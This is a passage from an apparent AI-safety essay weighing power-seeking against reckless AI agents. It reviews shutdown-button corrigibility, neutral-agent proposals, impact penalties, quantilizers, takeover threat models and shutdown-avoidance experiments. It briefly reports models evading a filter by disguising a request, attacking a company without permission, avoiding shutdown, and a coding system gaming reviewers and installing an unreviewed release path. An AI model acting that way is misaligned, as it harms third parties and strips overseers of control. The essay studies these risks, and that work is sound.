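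An agent like this still counts any harm it does before someone tries to shut it down, but it plans as if it will always be able to finish its work. For example, it might open a dam's gates at night, intending to close them in the morning, but if engineers switch it off before then, the gates will stay open.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study a version with a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives the value of its task. If somebody does, it receives the value of shutting down properly plus a correction:

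correction = (expected task value if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown value if somebody does)

The correction makes the outcome equally good for the agent, on average, whether or not someone presses the button, so the agent will not give up anything to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the agent learns whether someone has pressed the button, it acts exactly as if it believes that nobody will.

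That belief is dangerous because people usually press a shutdown button when something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent can run a power grid steadily or take a gamble, and engineers press the button if and only if there is a blackout. Under the agent's goal, a blackout is a loss of 100 units.

| | Steady | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Result without a blackout | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of a blackout | 0% | 50% |
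| True expected value | 10 | −40 |
| Value to the indifferent agent | 10 | 20 |

The agent gambles because it considers only the cases in which nobody presses the button, and there is no blackout in those cases. It would make the same choice even if the penalty for a blackout were raised to a million units.

Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might take "wild gambles". In their example, the agent earns 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It builds a small arm that presses its button on tails, and then values its prospects at 10 units instead of 5. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts if it has bad luck, so that people press the button for it. They suggest that the agent could consider what would happen if nobody were able to press the button, so that it again accounts for the blackout, but they leave this to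 future work.

They also describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would not accept even the smallest delay to make the machines stop when people shut the agent down. It gives no weight to whether the machines stop. It is not trying to keep them running, but if they do keep running, they could kill people on the site.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose going further by giving an agent the goal of being shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent that values shutdown too highly might cause harm on purpose to make people press its off-button. Such deliberate harm would be worse than recklessness. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is not so serious, because an agent with access to its own off-button would simply press it.

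### Thornley's neutral agents

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It might prefer making three paperclips to two before a shutdown at noon, but have no preference between stopping at noon and stopping at one o'clock. Thornley argues that a competent agent like this would be "neutral", meaning that it would never give up anything to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely.

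In one example, an agent can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it. An ordinary paperclip maximizer would resist, because resisting makes a longer run much more likely and so raises the expected number of paperclips from 1.2 to 1.8. The neutral agent allows shutdown because it compares runs of equal length, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in each (1 instead of 0 in a short run, and 3 instead of 2 in a long one).

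Thornley devotes a section of the paper to the recklessness of neutral agents. The main example is an agent that earns money for its user and can either work or steal:

| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Money earned at once | $1 | $2 |
| Chance of shutdown before the next step | 1% | 99% |
| Money earned at the next step, if still running | $100 | $100 |
| Expected total | $100 | $3 |
| Total in a short run | $1 | $2 |
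| Total in a long run | $101 | $102 |

Stealing earns a dollar more in a run of either length, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley accepts that this is a drawback and makes three points in reply:

- Any agent that is not fully aligned with people will sometimes make choices they dislike.
- The agent does not prevent people from shutting it down afterwards.
- People can then retrain it to care about the law. In the example, this lowers the immediate value of stealing from 2 to 0, and the agent chooses to work.

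Thornley concludes that repeated retraining could remove all the bad effects of this recklessness. This is convincing for a theft of two dollars, but retraining prompted by a fatal accident cannot help the people who died. The argument therefore works only if the agent's early mistakes are small enough for people to survive.

The theft example concerns an agent that is careless about its own survival, but neutrality can also distort how an agent weighs harm to others. A neutral agent gives each possible run length a fixed weight, even when its choice changes the real chances. Suppose the designers give early shutdown a weight of 1%, because it is usually rare. In the grid example, the agent would then value the gamble at 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8, compared with 10 for running the grid steadily. It treats a 50% risk of a blackout as a 1% risk. Because the agent still gives the blackout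 some weight, a large enough penalty would stop it, but the designers would have to count the blackout as a loss of more than 980 units.

Thornley also considers an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent does not mean to resist shutdown, but people can no longer stop it. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

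Thorstad compares a neutral agent to a person who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad's main concern is that neutral agents would perform poorly, because they give up the benefits of running for longer. The same mistake, ignoring how their actions change the chance of being shut down, also explains their recklessness.

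### Obedience and narrow focus

An agent could also avoid power-seeking by leaving every judgment to its operator. Suppose an operator tells an agent that manages a power grid to cut a line, without realizing that the line supplies a clinic. The agent has a map that shows the clinic, but its job is to follow the order. If it cuts the line without telling the operator about the clinic, it is reckless.

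Soares and colleagues set four requirements for a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction. It must tolerate attempts to change it or switch it off, not deceive its programmers, repair or at least report broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. An agent could meet all four requirements without ever mentioning the clinic.

Designers could require the agent, before it acts, to report any serious harm it can foresee and let the operator decide. This would not give the agent any more power. But it would take up people's time, and a fleet of agents that all raised warnings at once could overwhelm their operators, as Waymo's taxis did in San Francisco.

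Thorstad describes a less passive kind of obedience, in which the agent treats a request to stop as evidence that it is about to do harm. An agent that cares about people's preferences would then have its own reason to stop. This helps only after someone notices the danger and objects.

### Attainable utility preservation

Some designs try to limit power-seeking and side effects together. In attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, an agent pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Those goals can be random. For an action a,

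adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(nothing)

R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(a) measures how well the agent could pursue the i-th other goal after taking action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) measures the same after doing nothing. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a grid agent has three other goals and could score 10 on each if it did nothing:

| Action | Task reward | Scores available on other goals | Adjusted reward, λ = 1 | Adjusted reward, λ = 10 |
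|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a careful repair | 5 | 10, 9, 10 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Take a shortcut that burns out equipment | 6 | 10, 4, 7 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Seize the whole control system | 7 | 16, 15, 14 | 6.5 | 2.0 |

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages both seizing power and taking the destructive shortcut. If the penalty is weak, seizing power is still the agent's best choice, while λ above 150 would make the agent do nothing.

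Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that agents with this penalty avoided side effects in simple simulated environments without being told which effects counted. For example, an agent could reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner, where the box would be stuck. With the penalty, it could take a slightly longer path around the box. On the podcast AXRP, Turner said that later work in larger environments needed only one other goal, and that the agents sometimes did better at their original task than agents without a penalty.

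The interview also covers several ways in which the method can fail:

- **It measures the agent's abilities, not people's.** If none of the three goals depends on the neighboring region, leaving that region dark for two days costs the grid agent nothing. Turner explained that people's abilities are harder to measure.
- **Doing nothing can be the wrong comparison.** An agent opens a door, and wind is about to blow in and break a vase. Doing nothing now means a broken vase, so the agent pays a penalty for closing the door and saving it. Comparing its actions with a world in which it had never acted creates a different problem. An agent that cured cancer might then have a reason to kill as many people as cancer would have killed.
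- **Some decisions cannot wait.** Turner expects the method to have a lot of trouble when an agent must quickly make an irreversible choice that depends on what people really want.
- **Companies may weaken the penalty.** An agent with more freedom to affect the world gets more done, so Turner expects competition to push companies to allow too much.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adds that the original method gives no principled way to choose λ. Its version bases the penalty on scores from several independent evaluators instead of on the agent's abilities, and raises the penalty after each bad outcome until such outcomes are as rare as the user requires. This controls the average failure rate over a long period, which suits small, frequent harms but gives little protection against a catastrophe that happens before the penalty has risen.

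### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The motivating example is a reckless agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, does not choose the action with the highest score. It starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might take, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top share, q. If q is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original collection. Expected harm therefore cannot rise more than a hundredfold either:

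expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary actions

Suppose each ordinary decision by a human grid operator has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 billion loss, which makes the expected loss $1,000 per decision. For a quantilizer with q at 1%, the chance of the disaster is at most one in 10,000, and the expected loss is at most $100,000. That may be acceptable for a single decision, but not for 10,000 a year. At that rate, human operators would cause such a disaster about once a century, while the quantilizer could cause one every year without exceeding its guaranteed limit.

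The guarantee also weakens when an agent chooses each step of a plan separately. If a disaster requires two particular steps in a row, the quantilizer could make each step 100 times as likely, which would make the disaster 10,000 times as likely. The agent can avoid this by choosing among whole plans that people would ordinarily make, if designers can supply a realistic collection of them.

Quantilizers seem better suited to preventing takeovers than accidents. People rarely try to seize control of a power grid, so such attempts would still be very rare even after a hundredfold increase. But people often cut corners. If operators skip a safety check once in every 100 decisions, and skipping it always gives the highest scores, a quantilizer with q at 1% will skip it every time.

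Nobody has settled how to build a quantilizer with current methods. One participant in a discussion of risk-averse AI in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought calls training one an open problem.

### Risk-averse agents

The proposal discussed there was to give AI systems diminishing marginal utility, so that each extra unit of a resource is worth less to them than the one before. Suppose an agent values money by its square root and can either take $1 million for certain or try to seize $1 billion with a 1% chance of success. The certain million is worth 1,000 to the agent, while the attempt is worth 0.01 × 31,623, or about 316. The agent takes the million, although the attempt would bring in ten times as much money on average. One concern raised in the discussion is that AI systems might reason their way out of risk aversion.

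This kind of agent avoids risks to its own score, which may not include anyone else's losses. Risk aversion can even make it more willing to pass risks on to other people. Suppose a grid agent can get through a storm in two ways:

- Its own reserves give it an 80% chance of scoring 100 and a 20% chance of scoring 25, or 85 on average.
- Taking its neighbors' power gives it a certain score of 84.

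An agent that maximized its average score would use its own reserves. An agent that maximized the average square root of its score would rate using its reserves at 9.0 and using the neighbors' power at 9.2. It would therefore take the neighbors' power and leave them without electricity to make its own result certain.

Subtracting just 10 points for the neighbors' blackout would reverse this choice. Risk aversion becomes useful once the score counts harm to others, because the agent will try especially hard to avoid the largest losses.

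### What have experiments measured?

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment on Thornley's proposal. They trained small language models, and simple agents that collect coins in a grid world, with a reward that shrank each time an agent chose a run length it had chosen before. The agents learned to vary the length while still doing well within each run.

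Cullen and colleagues then gave the language models choices in which they could give something up to delay shutdown. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model. The researchers also measured how useful the agents were, but not whether they damaged anything on the way to a coin.

Tests of existing models leave a similar gap. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models that they would shut down partway through a set of math problems. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time, but the task gave them no opportunity to do significant harm. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, which could make it easier to study shutdown avoidance and recklessness in the same task.

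Overman and Bayati tested a penalty on unusual actions in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games. The penalty substantially reduced ethical violations without lowering the agents' reward. However, it discourages unusual actions in general and does not specifically target power-seeking.

None of these experiments tests whether curbing power-seeking makes an agent more reckless. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with and without a design such as Thornley's, giving them tasks with tempting but harmful shortcuts, and measuring how much harm they do and how often they try to avoid shutdown.

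### When does a cost for harm solve the problem?

For several of these designs, the timing of the penalty for harm matters. An agent with a short horizon gives little weight to a penalty that arrives in 90 days, and the agent that Soares and colleagues describe ignores any harm that always leads to a shutdown. Both would respond to a penalty applied at the moment of choice. In the grid example, the gamble carries a 50% chance of losing 100 units, so the designers could subtract the expected loss of 50 when the agent takes it. The indifferent agent would then value the gamble at 20 − 50 = −30 and run the grid steadily. Thornley's repair works the same way, because it lowers the value of stealing itself, whatever happens to the agent afterwards.

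Designers could also penalize an agent for building machines that don't stop, or for opening a dam's gates without arranging for someone else to close them. None of these penalties would give the agent a reason to keep itself running longer.

However, somebody has to estimate the risk before the agent acts, and an agent penalized according to that estimate has a reason to make its plans look safer than they are. Penalizing the agent in advance can remove the extra recklessness these designs create, but designers still face the usual problem of listing what the agent should avoid.

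Even with perfect estimates, a penalty for large effects, or a rule that keeps an agent to ordinary actions, would block helpful drastic actions as well as harmful ones. Cutting off power to some customers could have prevented the 2003 blackout, but FirstEnergy's operators never tried it, so an agent limited to their usual actions might not have tried it either.

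## How much of the risk from misaligned AI is of this kind, and how much priority should it get?

If a developer can make an agent less power-seeking only by making it more reckless, they have to decide which fault is worse. The answer depends on whether they most want to prevent disasters of any size, save lives, or protect humanity's whole future.

### The case that power-seeking dominates

Carlsmith argues that an agent that does not seek power is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, because it can do only as much harm as its existing power allows and won't try to keep that power when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem in time. He adds that not all catastrophic behavior scales up as power-seeking does. An agent that has taken some power can use it to take more, whereas a blackout stops spreading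 at the edge of the connected grid.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from Stuart Russell that helps show why scale matters. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person tumors to test treatments. The system is pursuing a cure and does not seek control for its own sake. But people would resist, so it could finish the plan only by deceiving or overpowering them. A reckless system that stopped when told to would harm far fewer people.

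Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation, proposed a general version of this idea, the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It holds that misaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent a reason to gain power. The argument has two steps:

- As long as people keep control over the future, they can still achieve much of what they want in the long run.
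- Unless an agent wants to harm people for its own sake, its only realistic reason to take that control away is to gain power for its own goal.

The first step depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Turner means something that destroys people's ability to get what they want. The 2003 blackout cost up to $10 billion but did not come close to destroying that ability, because people could repair the damage and carry on. The conjecture is therefore about something close to existential catastrophe, and has little bearing on accidents that kill dozens of people or cost a billion dollars.

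The word "tend" also leaves room for exceptions. Turner mentions an AI system that triggers a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. Turner doesn't describe the steps, but a blackout that disabled a country's warning systems during a crisis might look like the start of an attack. The conjecture also covers only a single capable system, not many similar agents acting at once. Turner has since added a warning that the argument wrongly treats the rewards used in training as an agent's goals.

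The nuclear example exposes a gap in Carlsmith's argument. Even if the damage an agent leaves behind is passive, people can respond to it by starting a war, which switching off the grid agent would not stop. Carlsmith notes a similar problem with pathogens and computer viruses, which replicate themselves and so resemble power-seeking agents more than nuclear contamination does. A reckless agent would most plausibly cause an existential catastrophe by setting off something that continues without it.

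### On which side does a reckless agent fall?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. The paper calls an AI system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. If the system did not know, the paper calls the harm a mistake. In its example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a line and causes an outage because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

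The plan concentrates on misalignment and on deliberate misuse by people. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of its scope for several reasons:

- A mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well as it does for human mistakes.
- Where people already defend a system against attackers, the same defenses should stop accidents.
- In few settings could a handful of actions cause severe harm without an adversary, and developers can keep AI out of those settings.

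By this definition, a reckless agent is misaligned. If the grid agent had read the maintenance record and overloaded the line anyway, the outage would be a case of misalignment rather than a mistake. Shah and colleagues also define knowledge broadly, to include factors that a system could in principle have predicted, so their definition covers much of the harm that an agent could easily foresee. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a reckless act to illustrate misalignment. An AI system asked to book movie tickets hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken.

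Shah and colleagues treat misalignment differently from mistakes mainly because a misaligned system is an adversary. A reckless agent is not trying to defeat anyone, so much of their case for giving mistakes less attention also applies to recklessness. Three of the four remedies they suggest for mistakes should also help with recklessness: keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, having a separate system check each action before it takes effect, and deploying agents in stages. The fourth, making AI systems more capable, may do little for an agent that already knows enough to avoid the harm.

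A reckless agent is also harder to contain than a mistaken one, because it may try to get around safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, for example, disguised a web request to get past a filter. An agent that had simply misread its instructions would have no reason to disguise the request.

A plan like this could therefore give recklessness too little attention. Tests for deception may miss a reckless agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone, and making the agent more capable may not stop it from being reckless. Shah and colleagues discuss misaligned systems with short-term goals, but consider them easier to identify and correct. They worry most about a system that deliberately disempowers people in pursuit of a long-term goal.

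Their standard for severe harm is also so high that an accident that killed 100 people might not meet it, so their confidence about mistakes does not imply that such accidents will be rare. They name two settings in which a mistake could plausibly do severe harm. The first is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without recognizing the danger. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which scientists have warned about. The second is military use, where competition might push countries to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. In either setting, an agent that saw the danger and went ahead anyway would be at least as great a threat as one that made a mistake.

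### The case that accidents matter more

Carlsmith's argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 requires six things to be true:

1. Developers can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that seek power but still look attractive to use.
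4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the first of these a probability of about 65%. If each of the other five were also 65% likely once the earlier ones had happened, the probability of all six would be about 7.5%.

A reckless catastrophe requires fewer conditions than a power-seeking one. The agent must have access to something important, care too little about other people's losses, and meet a situation in which causing harm helps with its task. The safeguards must then fail. Having fewer conditions doesn't necessarily make an outcome more likely, because one of them may be very improbable. But these conditions have already occurred together on a small scale, as when an agent deleted PocketOS's data.

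An accident also doesn't require a long-term goal. An agent whose only goal is to get through tonight's storm could black out a neighboring region. For deliberate disempowerment, by contrast, Shah and colleagues say they are most uncertain about whether training would give a system a harmful long-term goal. They rate this between very unlikely and plausible, and as of April 2025 they had not seen an example.

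Thorstad argues that discussions of power-seeking often run together claims of very different strength:

- Power would help an agent achieve many possible goals.
- Many intelligent agents will seek power.
- Many intelligent agents will seek so much power that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

The second claim does not follow from the first, because an agent can have several goals. Thorstad would find extra money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of punishment, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim is even stronger. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would not disempower humanity to get them to drink more. It would do that only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or valued something else so much that it outweighed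 everything people would lose.

Turner and others tried to support the case for expecting power-seeking with mathematics. They proved that an agent does best by keeping its options open under most ways of rearranging its rewards among the possible outcomes. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose between two others. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes, and staying on is best in four of them.

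Thorstad objects that this counting argument is weak evidence about real agents, because training does not assign values by shuffling them. Suppose a kind person could help an old woman cross the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favor one of the crimes, but that doesn't make a crime likely. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to go there. Either Dreamland is an easy solution to the problem of power-seeking, or agents would see that its states are all much alike, and counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what they will do.

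In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) respond to the related objection that moderate power often serves a goal as well as extreme power. They accept that this may be true of a limited goal, such as having fun tonight, but not of an open-ended one, such as maximizing pleasure, and they expect strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals. They add that an agent far superior to people might be able to disempower them with little effort. They describe the argument for takeover as credible but not established. Their replies are strongest for an agent already able to dominate humanity, and they assume such an agent from the start.

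Some of Thorstad's doubts also apply to recklessness. To show that language models understand more than their literal instructions, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now long out of date, whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. If this kind of understanding prevents models from seizing power, it should also prevent them from recklessly harming people.

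But it didn't stop Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company without permission. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do partway through a long task, so Thorstad's test is less reassuring about both dangers. Even so, the incidents so far are more direct evidence of danger from recklessness than from power-seeking, because breaking a limit to finish one task falls far short of disempowering humanity.

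Some arguments for catastrophe do not rely on power-seeking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's as one, and the theorem from Marklund and colleagues is another. But Marklund and colleagues imagine a superintelligent robot rearranging the world, and that robot would probably have to overcome people who tried to stop it, as in the cancer cure example.

### Which is likelier, which does more harm and which could be existential?

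These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different questions. The next table uses invented figures for a 20-year period to show how reckless agents could cause most of the catastrophes but almost none of the existential risk.

| | Reckless agents | Power-seeking agents | Reckless agents' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% |
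| Average deaths per catastrophe | 100,000 | 1 billion | – |
| Expected deaths | 50,000 | 50 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that a catastrophe is existential | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | – |
| Expected number of existential catastrophes | 0.000005 | 0.025 | 0.02% |

The average of 100,000 deaths for reckless agents assumes that a typical accident kills 500 people, but that one in 10,000 sets off a war or an epidemic that kills a billion. Without those rare cases, expected deaths would fall from 50,000 to 250. If one accident in 100 set off such a disaster, expected deaths would rise to 5 million, or about 9% of the total. Reckless agents' share of the total therefore depends much more on how often an accident sets off a disaster like these than on how often accidents happen.

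It also depends on how seriously we take the arguments for power-seeking. Someone persuaded by Thorstad might put the expected number of power-seeking catastrophes far below 0.05. If it were 0.00005 (one in 20,000) and the other figures stayed the same, the two kinds of agent would cause the same expected number of deaths. Power-seeking would still account for about 83% of the existential risk, because half of its catastrophes would be existential.

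Real estimates are harder to compare. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, a figure Carlsmith calls subjective and highly unstable, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. These estimates cover only power-seeking AI, so we would need a similar estimate for reckless agents to work out their share of the risk, and the insurance forecast by Trout and colleagues doesn't include one. We also can't compare Carlsmith's estimates directly with the chance of a billion-dollar accident, because an existential catastrophe is so much larger.

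The answer may also change over time. A company could give a present-day agent control of a power grid next year, but a takeover would require agents that could defeat people's efforts to stop them. If such agents are still some years away, accidents will make up nearly all of the risk until then.

### How much priority should accidents get?

Priority depends on how much harm additional effort would prevent, so a small share of the total risk does not necessarily mean a low priority. On the table's figures, however, reducing deaths from reckless agents by 10% would save 5,000 lives on average, while reducing deaths from power-seeking agents by just 0.1% would save 50,000.

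That favors the second program, but the first could still be well worth its cost. If each catastrophe from reckless AI caused $5 billion of damage, the expected loss over 20 years would be $2.5 billion. Preventing a tenth of that loss would be worth $250 million, not counting lives saved. A government can justify that kind of spending without settling whether AI systems will ever try to take over.

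Companies have good reasons to prevent accidents that hurt themselves, such as the one that lost Knight Capital over $460 million of its own money. They have weaker reasons to protect everyone else. Suppose a safeguard costs a utility $20 million and reduces the chance of a $5 billion blackout from 2% to 1%. It prevents $50 million of losses on average, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But if the utility would have to pay only a tenth of the losses from a blackout, the safeguard saves it only $5 million on average, and the utility does better without it. Regulation, insurance requirements or wider liability could give companies stronger reasons to buy such safeguards.

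Customers also put some pressure on AI developers because, as Carlsmith notes, a system that doesn't behave as its designers intend is often less useful. But usefulness and safety can conflict, as when Anthropic released the more usable but slightly less safe version of Mythos 5.

No company could compensate humanity for an AI takeover, so companies' own incentives are even less adequate for preventing one. Public effort is therefore most valuable against power-seeking and accidents that hurt people outside the company using the agent, and least necessary for accidents that mainly hurt the company itself.

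Accidents also tend to give warning. After an agent deletes a database, people can study what went wrong and fix the causes before an agent controls something more important. A power-seeking system may not give them that chance. Shah and colleagues describe a coding system that learns to pursue approval for its changes, whatever their quality. It takes shortcuts only where reviewers are unlikely to notice, so its early record looks like a success. Once its developers trust it with more access and less oversight, it installs a weakness that lets it release code without review. This possibility is a strong reason to study power-seeking before there is clear evidence of harm, whereas work on accidents can rely more on lessons from past failures.

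Still, a warning helps only if people act on it in time. The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX was a warning about its flight-control software, but regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

Some safeguards address both problems, which makes the choice between them less stark. Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system like an employee who might be working against the company, by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Those measures would also have limited the damage from several of the accidents with coding agents. Other safeguards help mainly with one problem. Backups are very useful after a careless deletion but do little against an agent that is trying to keep control. Asking an agent to list the side effects of its plan should work well unless the agent is hiding them.

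A measure against one problem can also make the other worse. Shah and colleagues warn that training a system on a monitor's verdicts could teach it to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it. A developer who reduced visible accidents this way might lose the warnings those accidents provide. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, since an agent that reliably does what its user wants will also serve a malicious user. Training an agent to avoid harming outsiders should reduce recklessness without making misuse easier, because such an agent has a reason to refuse harmful orders.

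Safeguards that work against both power-seeking and accidents caused by reckless AI should come first. After that, long-term research should focus more on power-seeking, because it carries most of the existential risk. Rules for people who run power grids, laboratories and weapons should give more weight to accidents, because these could do severe damage even if no AI system ever seeks power.

### What would change the share?

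Several developments would raise the share of the risk that comes from reckless agents:

- Very capable agents keep passing up chances to gain lasting power during long tasks. This would count against Carlsmith's hypothesis that faulty goals usually lead to power-seeking.
- Utilities, armies or laboratories give agents direct control without limits that work independently of the agent.
- An agent's accident starts something that continues without it, such as a military escalation, even if people manage to contain it.

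Others would lower it:

- Agents start keeping money or access for later tasks, or resist shutdown in ordinary use.
- Researchers find that training has given a model a long-term goal that nobody intended.
- Newer models continue to become less reckless, as Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's tests.

If recklessness and power-seeking have the same cause, such as a tendency to put the task above any limit on it, then reckless incidents would also be evidence about power-seeking, and fixing one might help fix the other. Researchers could test for a shared cause by training a model to be less reckless and measuring whether it also seeks less power.
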